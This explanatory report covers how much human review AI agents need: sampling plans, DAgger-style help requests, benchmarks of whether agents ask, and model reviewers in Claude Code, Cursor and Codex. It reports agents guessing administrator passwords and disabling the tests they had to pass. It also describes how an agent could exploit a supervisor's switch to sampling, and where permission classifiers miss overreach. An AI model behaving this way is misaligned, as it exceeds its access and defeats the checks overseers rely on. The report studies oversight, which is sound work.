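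The coding reviewer has time for 40 of the 50 risky changes, and each review is worth $507 after paying for her time. The company should buy five more hours a week, enough to review the other ten. It should stop there because the next change in line is routine, and reviewing it would lose $46. When reviews differ in length, she should rank them by value per minute, so a ten-minute check worth $100 comes before a half-hour one worth $200.

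Wu and colleagues assume that the right answer is revealed after every task, no matter who did it. Supervisors can rarely count on this, because nobody learns whether an unread change was sound. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*. In their model, a system receives each answer from a language model with a confidence level, and either accepts it or sends it to an expert who may have a backlog. The system gets feedback on whether an answer was right only if the expert reviews it, and only after the wait.

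The best policy sends an answer to the expert if the expected penalty for an error exceeds the penalty for a review plus that for the delay one more case adds to the queue. In the main experiments, the penalty for a review is a quarter of that for a wrong answer, and each waiting case adds 3 percent of the wrong-answer penalty per round. The expert has a 35 percent chance of clearing a case in any round. If waiting added no penalty, the system should send any answer with less than a 75 percent chance of being right. With the waiting penalty, the threshold at the end of a run is 69 percent if the queue is empty and 35 percent if four cases are waiting. The same answer may therefore be worth checking when the queue is short but not when it is long.

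Since the system learns only from answers it checks, a lucky run of correct answers early on could lead it to stop checking a confidence level permanently. To prevent this, Saketos and colleagues use the low end of the plausible range for the model's accuracy, so the system checks a lot at first and less as evidence accumulates. In their simulations, a version that used plain averages did stop checking in this way. Treating the model's confidence as its actual accuracy worked tolerably on mathematics questions. It added 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as their best learning method on medical exam questions, where the larger model was right only 79 percent of the time even when all 20 of its answers matched.

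They assume that the expert is always right, which means *d* = 1 and *f* = 0. The hotel-review result shows how wrong this assumption can be, and a system that relies on it will send too much work to a reviewer who is weaker than the model. Other versions divide cases among several fallible experts with separate workload limits, or account for reviewer fatigue.

### Sampling plans

Factories used rules to adjust inspection long before anyone trained a model to do it. In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published a plan for inspecting goods coming off a production line. As *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes it, the inspector checks every unit until *i* in a row are free of defects, then checks only a fraction *s* of them until she finds a defect, when she returns to checking every unit.

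The plan needs no estimate of the error rate, yet the amount of checking follows it. If each unit has the same chance *p* of being defective, the chance that *i* in a row are sound is *Q* = (1 − *p*)^*i*. A spell of full checking lasts (1 − *Q*)/(*pQ*) units on average, and a spell of sampling lasts 1/(*sp*). Combining the two, the long-run share that the inspector checks is

*s*/(*s* + (1 − *s*)*Q*).

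With *i* = 100 and *s* = 0.1, and an inspector who finds and repairs every defect she looks at, the plan gives these results:

| Error rate | Average spell of full checking | Average spell of sampling | Share checked | Defects that get through, per 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 105 units | 10,000 units | 11% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 173 | 1,000 | 23% | 7.7 |
| 2% | 327 | 500 | 46% | 10.9 |
| 5% | 3,358 | 200 | 95% | 2.5 |

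The most defects get through when the error rate is about 2 percent, which is low enough to allow long periods of sampling. In the long run, the plan lets through at most about 11 defects per 1,000 items, however bad the production line is. Manufacturers liked the plan because it guaranteed this limit.

The ceiling depends on having enough inspectors. For a coding agent that submits 200 changes a week, the plan requires about 23 hours of close reading at a 1 percent error rate and 95 hours at 5 percent. A reviewer with 20 hours could not follow the plan when the agent got worse, which is when it would be most useful. The company would have to hold back the unread changes or quickly find another reviewer. The industrial standard *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling of a Stream of Product* includes a variant in which full checking resumes only after several defects.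 This avoids a lot of extra checking after a single chance fault, but it responds more slowly to a real decline.

The ceiling also depends on the catch rate. If the inspector finds only 80 percent of defects, a line with a 5 percent error rate appears to have a 4 percent rate, so it is sampled instead of fully inspected more often than it should be. She also misses a fifth of the defects in the units she does check. Together, these two effects raise the number of defects that get through from 2.5 to about 15 per 1,000. ASTM, which publishes the standard, has a remedy called checking inspection, in which the supplier samples units that have already been fully inspected to see how well the inspectors did. For the coding agent, a colleague could re-read a tenth of the changes that the reviewer had passed.

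Dodge assumed a stable error rate. Lieberman's *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (1953) proved that the plan still guarantees a ceiling without that assumption, though the ceiling can be much higher. Suppose a subordinate works perfectly during the 100 fully checked units and gets everything wrong once sampling begins. Sampling one unit in ten takes ten units on average to find a defect, so nine defective units get through in every 110, or 82 per 1,000. An AI agent that could tell when its supervisor had switched to sampling could come close to this rate. Random sampling still limits the damage, because the agent cannot avoid the checks for long.

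The long-run figures also take time to become accurate. Mayureesawan simulated production lines of different lengths and found that the formulas for Dodge's plan were very good approximations at every setting once a line had made 2,000 units. The coding agent would need ten weeks to submit that many changes.

### Checks that are meant for learning

A supervisor who wants to know how good the agent is should spread her checks differently from one who wants to catch its faults. In their work on survey questions, Ye and colleagues study how to divide a budget for human answers among many tasks to measure each task's average answer as accurately as possible. The best number of human answers for a task is proportional to √(*wA*/*c*), where *w* is the task's importance, *A* is the variation in its human answers that the AI's predictions leave unexplained, and *c* is the price of one human answer.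 If importance and price are equal, a task with four times the unexplained variation gets twice as many answers.

For the coding agent, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with fault rate *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.120 for risky changes and 0.020 for routine ones. If estimating both fault rates matters equally and nothing else helps predict the outcome, she should use about 29 of her 40 readings on risky changes and 11 on routine ones. To catch the most faults, she would use all 40 on risky changes. She therefore has to decide how many faults she is willing to let through to learn the routine rate.

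The supervisor does not know *A* at the start. The method, TRD-UCB, learns it during the checking. After each human answer, it re-estimates *A* for that task and works out how much one more answer would reduce the error in each task per dollar. It uses the top of the plausible range for *A*, so a task that happened to look easy after a few answers still gets enough attention to correct the mistake. (UCB stands for upper confidence bound.)

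In a simulation with 2,000 human answers, TRD-UCB came within 3.4 percent of the best possible value on its measure of error, while an even split of the answers was 36.4 percent off. It matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7 percent fewer answers. On the real survey, it saved at most 4.5 percent. One reason may be that checking grows with the square root of difficulty, so a tenfold difference in difficulty calls for only about a threefold difference in checking. When Ye and colleagues constructed cases in which importance, cost and difficulty varied together, the method cut the error by up to 40 percent compared with an even split. A company whose kinds of work are similar could divide its audits evenly and lose little accuracy.

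### Where a fixed quality target leads

Some companies set a quality target and then work out how much checking it requires. Azevedo gives a formula for this. If the agent gets a share σ of its work right before review, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors in the work she checks, she must review at least (*T* − σ)/((1 − σ)*d*) of the output to reach a target *T*. With σ = 0.55, *d* = 0.65 and a target of 80 percent, she must review about 85 percent of the output.

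The coding agent gets 95 percent of its changes right. If the reviewer catches 80 percent of the faults in the changes she reads, she needs to read 75 percent of all changes, or 150 a week, to reach a target of 98 percent. The formula assumes that she picks changes without regard to risk. If she reads all 50 risky changes first, she removes 5.6 of the 10 faults on average, and another 25 routine changes bring the total to the 6 she needs, so she reads 75 changes instead of 150. She can't reach a target above 99 percent even if she reads everything, because she misses a fifth of the faults. For a higher target, the company would need a better agent or a better reviewer.

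Azevedo also proposes a rule for how much work of each kind to delegate under supervision. It minimises a cost that grows with the square of the amount delegated, while requiring a given amount of correct output. Each kind of task has an amount α and a success rate σ, and the cost of α is α²/√(σ(1 − σ)). Setting the extra cost of a little more delegation equal to its extra correct output, times a constant, gives an amount proportional to

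σ × √(σ(1 − σ)).

The amount of checking peaks at a success rate of 75 percent. It is 77 percent of the peak at a success rate of 50 percent, 64 percent at 95 percent, and 30 percent at 99 percent. Azevedo reasons that reviewers find little to correct in very strong work, while very weak work needs so much redoing that supervision barely helps.

α is the amount of work that the agent does under supervision, which Azevedo distinguishes from the share that a person reviews, so this result doesn't imply that middling subordinates should be checked most. By the value-of-review formula, if losses and the catch rate are fixed, reviewing is always worth more as the error rate rises. Its value peaks at a middling error rate only if something else changes, for example if repairing very bad work takes the reviewer longer than doing it herself. In that case, it may be more sensible not to delegate the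 work at all.

The position of the peak also depends on the choice of cost. Azevedo takes the square-root term from information geometry, a branch of statistics that measures how distinguishable two error rates are, and notes that a cost proportional to α would give a very different answer, concentrating on the tasks with the best ratio of output to cost. The rule gives no extra weight to tasks where errors do more damage. It also treats outcomes as simply right or wrong, fixes the catch rate and assumes that agents do not adapt to their reviewer. The main tests are simulations that share these assumptions and do not compare the rule with strong alternatives, such as the learning methods above. This evidence is too weak to justify setting a policy around 75 percent. The formula for the minimum share of work to review is better supported because it follows from simple counting.

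### Widening authority one skill at a time

All these rules can adjust the amount of checking in small steps, whereas *The Digital Apprentice*, by Weber and Taneja, uses four broad stages for each skill. An agent starts by only observing. It then produces drafts that a person reviews in full. At the third stage, it does work that a person must approve before it takes effect, and at the fourth it works alone while software monitors it for a decline in performance. An agent could be at the last stage for documentation and still at the first for database changes.

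A skill can be promoted from one working stage to the next only if the share of outputs that needed correction is below a set limit and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. If the company has a reliable automatic scorer, enough of the outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion. The system demotes a skill without authorisation if corrections become too frequent or the work looks too unlike what the agent has seen before. This asymmetry makes sense where a premature promotion does more harm than some unnecessary checking.

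The conditions need adjustment before use. As written, an agent with no corrections in either period could not be promoted under them, because its rate has not fallen. Short evaluation periods are also a weak test. If the limit is 5 percent and the period is 40 outputs, the agent may have at most two corrections. An agent whose true correction rate is 10 percent would still meet that limit 22 percent of the time, and it gets another try every period. With 300 outputs per period, it would meet the limit well under 1 percent of the time.

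A careless reviewer also produces a clean record, so Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting known errors to see whether she finds them. Their own trial, with 40 to 60 prompts in each part, instead measured whether an agent's answers improved after it learned one professional's methods. The average score from an AI judge rose from 0.717 to 0.957. No agent was promoted or demoted, so how well the rule works in practice remains unknown.

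### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, regardless of the value of a single review. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Gaube and colleagues describe the purpose as reducing the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. Article 14 sets no minimum share of outputs to check, so a provider could use any of the methods above to help decide how much checking is proportionate.

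A good record is unlikely to justify very light oversight on its own. It lowers *p*, but a wrongly refused loan harms the applicant just as much when such errors are rare. Article 14 also calls for stronger oversight of more autonomous systems, whereas a scheme that matches supervision to competence grants autonomy while reducing checking. A company that wants to do both will probably have to show that it can still detect a decline in performance and stop the system.

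The obligation does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The new date for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

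## Letting the subordinate ask for help

In the schemes described so far, the supervisor decides what to check. The agent can also start the exchange by stopping to ask a question or handing over control. Suppose a ticket requires the coding agent to round refunds but doesn't specify which way. The agent can notice the gap while writing the code, whereas the reviewer would find it only by reading the finished change. Answering the agent's question would take her two minutes and might save a half-hour review. But this works only if the agent recognises the gap and asks.

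### Corrections where the learner goes wrong

Much of the research comes from robotics, where programs often learn a task by copying an expert's recorded actions (imitation learning). *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why plain copying is fragile. Suppose the learner makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the situations the expert met. One mistake can lead it into a situation the expert never met, where it has nothing to copy and makes more mistakes. Over *T* steps, the expected number of mistakes can reach *T*²ε. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes. If the learner were equally reliable in the situations it reached by itself, it would make 0.1 mistakes on average.

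Their remedy was DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. First, the expert performs the task and the learner trains on the recording. Then the learner performs the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action she would have taken. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In a kart-racing game, a learner that only copied did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the learner no longer fell off the track.

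DAgger gathers the right corrections, but the expert has to label every situation. In a later version, HG-DAgger, she labels only what she chooses to correct, taking over when she sees the robot struggling, so she has to watch it all the time. The alternative is for the robot to call her when it needs help.

### Asking within a budget of human time

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, had a robot call a person when a situation was either novel or risky. They measured novelty by training several copies of the robot's control program on different samples of the expert's data and checking how much the copies disagreed about what to do next. They defined risk as one minus the estimated chance of completing the task from that point. A robot needs both measures because some familiar steps, such as threading a ring over a peg, are still easy to get wrong.

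The supervisor chooses how often she is willing to be called, say at 1 percent of steps. The robot then sets separate thresholds for novelty and risk, each at the level that 1 percent of its past situations exceeded. In a simulated ring-and-peg task, novelty triggered calls at 1.15 percent of steps and risk at 0.79 percent. The total was nearly 2 percent because each threshold was set for 1 percent, so a supervisor who wants 1 percent overall should split that rate between the two.

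After training, the robot completed the task alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. With either one of the triggers removed, it completed 49. Ten people then looked after three simulated robots while playing a memory card game, which they had to pause whenever a robot asked for help. The study also included two older methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, in which the robot asks for help when it predicts that its action will differ from the person's. With HG-DAgger, people watched the robots continuously and had no time for the game.

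| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Robot successes | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

SafeDAgger interrupted people most often, and both the robots and the people did worst with it. The study was small, but it suggests that badly chosen requests for help can take up a lot of the supervisor's time without helping the subordinate much.

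### A few people and many robots

When several robots ask for help at once, someone has to decide which to help first. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) gave each robot a priority score and sent each free supervisor to the highest-scoring robot that nobody was helping. Their best rule ranked stuck robots first, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, this rule ignored stuck robots so that people spent their time teaching instead of resetting robots that would soon get stuck again.

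They judged each rule by its return on human effort. For *M* people and *N* robots with *R* successes in total and *H* units of human time, it is

(*M*/*N*) × *R*/(1 + *H*).

With 10 people, 100 robots, 2,000 successes and 399 units of human time, the return is 0.1 × 2,000/400 = 0.5. If the robots learn to achieve the same number of successes with 199 units, the return doubles to 1. The measure counts successes but not damage, so a robot that breaks something lowers the return only through the lost success and the time someone spends resetting the robot.

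With 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors, the rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. However, the supervisors were trained programs, and the model assumed they always knew what every robot was doing and could switch between robots instantly. In a physical test with four robot arms and two people, the advantage was small. One likely reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, so a robot trained on their choices looks uncertain even when it doesn't need help.

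### What replaced these methods

A threshold for asking for help is only as reliable as the estimate behind it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes this point about requests that depend on novelty and risk. Many of these estimates come from the robot's own control program, so engineers have to recalibrate them whenever the program changes. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) instead uses a separate model that estimates from camera images how much of the task the robot has completed. The robot calls for help if that estimate drops sharply or stops rising.

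Reward-DAgger used the same settings for eight tasks, four of them on a physical robot. On those four, it raised the average success rate without help from 49 to 64 percent after two rounds of corrections, compared with 53 percent for ThriftyDAgger. Each result rests on only 20 trials per task, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. ThriftyDAgger often called for help during attempts that were going well, while Reward-DAgger rarely did. But Reward-DAgger calls only after something has visibly gone wrong. This delay is acceptable if the robot can undo the mistake, such as by picking up a dropped towel, but not if it has broken a glass.

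Calls should become rarer as the robots learn. In *ARMADA* (2025), where robots detect their own failures and call a shared operator, the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining. The drop was 8.8 points for an older system, Sirius, though ARMADA started with more interventions. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) used trials with one robot to estimate that ten would keep a shared operator busy 8.5 to 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task. Those are averages, so several robots could still call at once.

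*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) goes further and removes the requests for corrections. Its robots first learned from human demonstrations and corrections, but adding more robots eventually stopped improving performance on two of the harder tasks and made it worse on a third, possibly because people could not watch and correct so many. After that, the robots practised alone, and people only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of its behaviour from just before the end, found similar moments in the fleet's successful attempts, and trained more heavily on those.

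With up to 96 robots in training, average success across five tasks rose from 81.0 to 97.3 percent. In a smaller test with 16 robots, training on all the successes equally, without searching for relevant moments, cut success from 86.7 to 64.2 percent. The method saves skilled labour, but people still had to judge every attempt. It suits tasks such as packing a phone, where a person can quickly tell whether the robot succeeded.

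### Asking when more than one action is plausible

If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the robot should ask which. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a system that uses conformal prediction to decide when the robot should ask. This statistical method turns a model's confidence into a set of plausible answers.

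A language model proposes four possible actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. To calibrate the system, researchers collect *N* example situations and label the correct action in each. The score for each example is one minus the probability the model gave to the correct action. For a target error rate of ε, the researchers sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

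With 99 examples and a target of 10 percent, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score (100 × 0.9). If that score is 0.82, the system keeps every action in a new situation that the model gives a probability of at least 18 percent (1 − 0.82). If the model gives the plastic bowl 55 percent and the metal one 38 percent, both stay in the set and the robot asks for help. If it gives the plastic bowl 85 percent and nothing else more than 10 percent, the set holds one action and the robot carries it out. The robot also asks for help when the set is empty.

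The 90th smallest score works because the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 examples, so its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs. In 90 of those positions, it is no higher than the 90th smallest. The set therefore contains the correct action at least 90 percent of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. A worse model produces larger sets and more questions. In a kitchen task with a target of 85 percent, GPT-3.5 still met the target, but it needed help in 86 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent for Google's PaLM 2.

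The guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as new situations. With only 99 examples, about one calibration set in 20 would give a true rate below 85 percent. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter internal target to be 99 percent sure of reaching the rate they wanted. The guarantee is also an average over easy and hard cases. If 80 percent of instructions are clear, the set could contain the right action for 98 percent of those and only 58 percent of the ambiguous ones, and the overall rate would still be 90 percent.

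Even with the guarantee, the robot can be right less than 90 percent of the time when it acts alone. Suppose it acts alone in 40 cases out of 100 and asks for help in the other 60. If all 10 misses are among the 40, a quarter of its unsupervised actions are wrong and the guarantee still holds.

The guarantee may no longer hold if the robot moves to a different kitchen, gets a user who phrases requests differently or runs on a new language model, because the new scores may not resemble the old ones. Recalibrating fixes this, and labelling 400 examples of multi-step tasks took about four hours. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the robot perceives the objects properly and can carry out the action it chooses. In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87 percent of the time but completed only 76 percent of the tasks.

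Multi-step tasks need another adjustment because each action affects what the robot sees next. KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks, scoring each by the step where the model gave the correct action the lowest probability. In a food-sorting test with a target success rate of 75 percent, the robot completed 74 percent of tasks with help and 38 percent without, but it asked for help in 92 percent of trials. *CoFineLLM* (2025) uses the same calibration method but fine-tunes the planning model to suit it.

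### Do language-model agents ask?

Coding tools such as Claude Code already let an agent put questions to its user. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask when they need to. They took 300 software and database tasks and, in each, removed or obscured three to five pieces of information that the agent could not guess. A simulated colleague supplied a missing piece only if the agent's question was aimed at it. These are the results for the database tasks, where a model passed if any of three attempts succeeded:

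| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

No model passed more than 10 percent of the software tasks when it had to ask for missing information. The test is strict, because an agent must fill every gap to pass. A typical task has four gaps, so an agent with an 80 percent chance of asking about each one would ask about all four only about 41 percent of the time. These models date from early 2026 and newer ones may do better, but the results show that an agent can be very good at a task and still poor at noticing what it hasn't been told.

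Asking every question at the start would not solve this, because most of the gaps become visible only once the work is under way. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given only the task description and could not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61 to 11 percent.

Agents can also fail to ask for help even when they have plenty of evidence that they are stuck. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models software to repair and then broke something in the working environment, for instance by making the source files read-only. In 98.6 percent of the runs that needed outside help, the agent gathered enough evidence to establish that it needed help, usually within about the first ten steps. Yet a third of these runs continued until they used up their 80-step budget. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or disabled the tests they were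 supposed to pass.

Giving the agents a tool for handing a task over to a person, and telling them that an unfinished task was acceptable, cut the share that ran out of steps from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. It also led some agents to give up on problems that a retry would have solved. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, hardly used the tool, but a simple program that recognised when it showed signs of being stuck and prompted a review raised its later task success from 7.6 to 21.8 percent. The handover notes nearly always named the obstacle, but more than a third only partly described the agent's progress, so the next person would have had to work out what the agent had already done.

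### Training agents to ask better questions

Agents can learn to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for covering the gaps with few irrelevant questions. The reward was based on the harmonic mean of the last two columns in the table, which is low if either one is low, so an agent that asks 50 questions to cover four gaps out of five scores only 14.5 percent. The trained model asked better questions and had a higher pass rate, and training on one kind of task helped with the other.

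Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, trained a separate helper model to decide when an agent should use one of a fixed number of requests for help. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) values each question by how far the answer moves the agent's beliefs towards what the user wants. By this measure, asking whether to round refunds up or down is worth a lot if the agent thought both equally likely, and nothing if it was already sure of the right answer.

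It also helps to separate doubt about the request from doubt about the work. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent scores how much the request leaves open and, separately, how confident it is in its next action. If the first score passes a threshold, the agent must ask the user. A user can say which way to round a number, but may not be able to help with a subtle timing bug, which calls for a test or a stronger reviewer.

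Needless questions can quickly use up a reviewer's time. If the coding agent asked one question about each of its 200 weekly changes and each took six minutes to answer, the reviewer would spend all of her 20 hours answering them. Agents do ask needless questions. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that models sought help even when doing so was certain to lower their score. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), the agent gets a fixed number of optional questions per conversation. Steps that company policy requires, such as getting explicit approval before a consequential action, do not count towards the limit. Without that exemption, an agent that had used up its questions might skip a mandatory approval.

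A company can't assume that a new model will ask questions as often as the old one. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared three OpenAI models on a task where a person's instructions for placing a piece could be ambiguous. GPT-5 asked by far the most questions, while the older GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.5 asked very few. If an agent asks fewer questions after an upgrade, it might need less help, or it might only be guessing more.

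### Confident errors

The main weakness of all these schemes is that a confidently wrong agent has no reason to ask for help. Trinh and colleagues found that agents often settled on the wrong database table or definition early and then saw nothing to ask about.

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), an agent keeps estimating its chance of success and hands the task to a stronger model when doing so has the higher expected value. Suppose a correct result is worth $500, the stronger model succeeds 98 percent of the time, and handing over costs $25. The agent should hand over whenever its own chance of success is below 0.98 − 25/500 = 0.93. If its true chance is 70 percent but it estimates 95 percent, it keeps the task and earns $115 less on average than it would by handing over. The method also failed in the paper's simulations when the agent's estimate was miscalibrated.

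Calibration is not enough if an agent is hardly more confident in its good work than in its bad work, as in the software repairs that Kaddour and colleagues studied. If such an agent asked for help with the 40 changes it was least confident about, the reviewer would find hardly more bad ones than if she picked 40 at random.

Even useful requests for help can miss faults. Suppose the coding agent asks about 20 of its 200 changes, and these contain 4 of its 10 faults. The requests are useful, since 20 percent of those changes are faulty, compared with about 3 percent of the rest. But if the reviewer read only those changes, she would miss the other six faults. She should therefore keep some of her 40 weekly readings for random audits and for risky changes that the agent did not ask about. She should also record the fault rate in each group. If the risky changes it asks about are no more likely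 to be faulty than the risky changes it doesn't, she can't take the lack of a request as evidence that a change is safe.

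## Using models as the first reviewers

A confidently wrong agent won't ask for help, but a second model can check its work. Models are cheap and fast enough to read all 160 changes that the reviewer has no time for. Companies usually arrange this as tiered review. Fixed rules pass the cases that are almost certainly harmless, a cheap model screens the rest, a slower model re-examines whatever the cheap one flagged, and a person sees only what remains.

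A model's flag can make a routine change worth reading if the model catches enough of the faulty ones. Routine changes are faulty 2 percent of the time, so reading one at random loses about $46. Suppose a model screens 150 routine changes, flags half of the 3 faulty ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 147 sound ones. About 17 percent of the changes it flags are faulty, and reading one of them gains about $14. If it flags only a fifth of the faulty changes, only 7.5 percent of the flagged changes are faulty, and reading one loses about $24.

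Each added tier is also another chance to miss a fault, because a fault that one tier misses never reaches the next. If the rules catch 90 percent of the faults, the cheap model flags 80 percent of those, and the slow model confirms 90 percent of the faults flagged, then only about 65 percent of all faults reach the person.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve each command or file change, and users approved nearly all of them. Auto mode hands most of these decisions to a model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

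| Tier | What it covers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and actions the user has specifically allowed | Goes ahead |
| 2 | Edits to files inside the project, which the user can review through version control | Goes ahead |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands and web requests | A classifier allows or blocks it |

Auto mode ignores any permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one covering every Python command. Otherwise, the classifier would not check the most dangerous actions.

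The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. It first answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reasons about the same question and answers again. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool outputs. Including the explanations and outputs made it worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Withholding the user's messages too made it block things that users had plainly asked for.

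A block doesn't normally interrupt anyone. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in total, auto mode stops the agent and returns control to the user. If the agent is running without a user present, the session ends.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached. Stage one alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of the overreaching ones. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4 percent but misses rose to 17 percent. If 10 in every 10,000 actions overreached, these rates would give:

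| Per 10,000 actions | Stage one alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 849 | 40 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Overreaching actions missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Share of blocks that are justified | 1% | 17% |

Stage two prevents about 780 false alarms for each extra overreaching action it lets through. Without it, returning control to a person after 20 blocks would hardly work, because the false-alarm rate would be 8.5 percent instead of 0.4 percent. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 actions instead of about 5,000.

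The 17 percent is a rough figure, based on 9 misses in 52 actions, with a 95 percent interval of about 9 to 30 percent. The 52 actions came from cases that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so they provide little evidence about overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous requests and found far more misses.

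### Comparing flagged sessions

Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did, as well as a comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026.

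Anthropic used only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model then graded how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Harm scored 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

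This is weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm, because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 12 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all 12. If they flagged 190 manual sessions and 500 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3 percent (12/190) and 2.4 percent (12/500), even though the two modes were equally harmful. Anthropic found the same gap at every severity level it tested, but flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode could produce that too.

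Users also chose their own mode. People who worked on production systems may have preferred manual approval, which would make that mode look worse. But auto mode users may have left the agent running for longer, giving it more chances to do damage. Assigning modes at random and counting harm across all sessions would settle which mode does less harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

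### Auto-review in Cursor and Codex

Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, uses a small model to review actions not already covered by its allowlists or its sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what an agent can affect. The reviewer can open files before it decides, because a command such as "python script.py" may be safe or dangerous depending on the script's contents. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and that about 7 percent of chats are interrupted at least once. They say that some business customers previously had about 40 percent of actions blocked.

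Those figures show that the system rarely gets in the way, but they don't measure how many dangerous actions it misses. To test the system, Cursor labelled 6,122 examples from its own developers' sessions and generated artificial cases of rarer dangers. It also ran the same case several times. If the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four, Cursor took this as a sign that its instructions to the reviewer were unclear.

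OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

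The Codex reviewer refused 90.3 percent of artificial overreaching actions, but that doesn't show that it is better than auto mode, which was tested on real ones. Trębacz and colleagues also found that stronger models were better at recognising risk and what the user intended. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls the system "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes who answers approval requests without changing which actions need approval.

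All three systems check whether an action is safe and authorised, not whether the work is correct. An agent with permission to edit the refund code may still make it round refunds the wrong way. For the 160 unread changes, the company also needs a model that looks for faults in the code.

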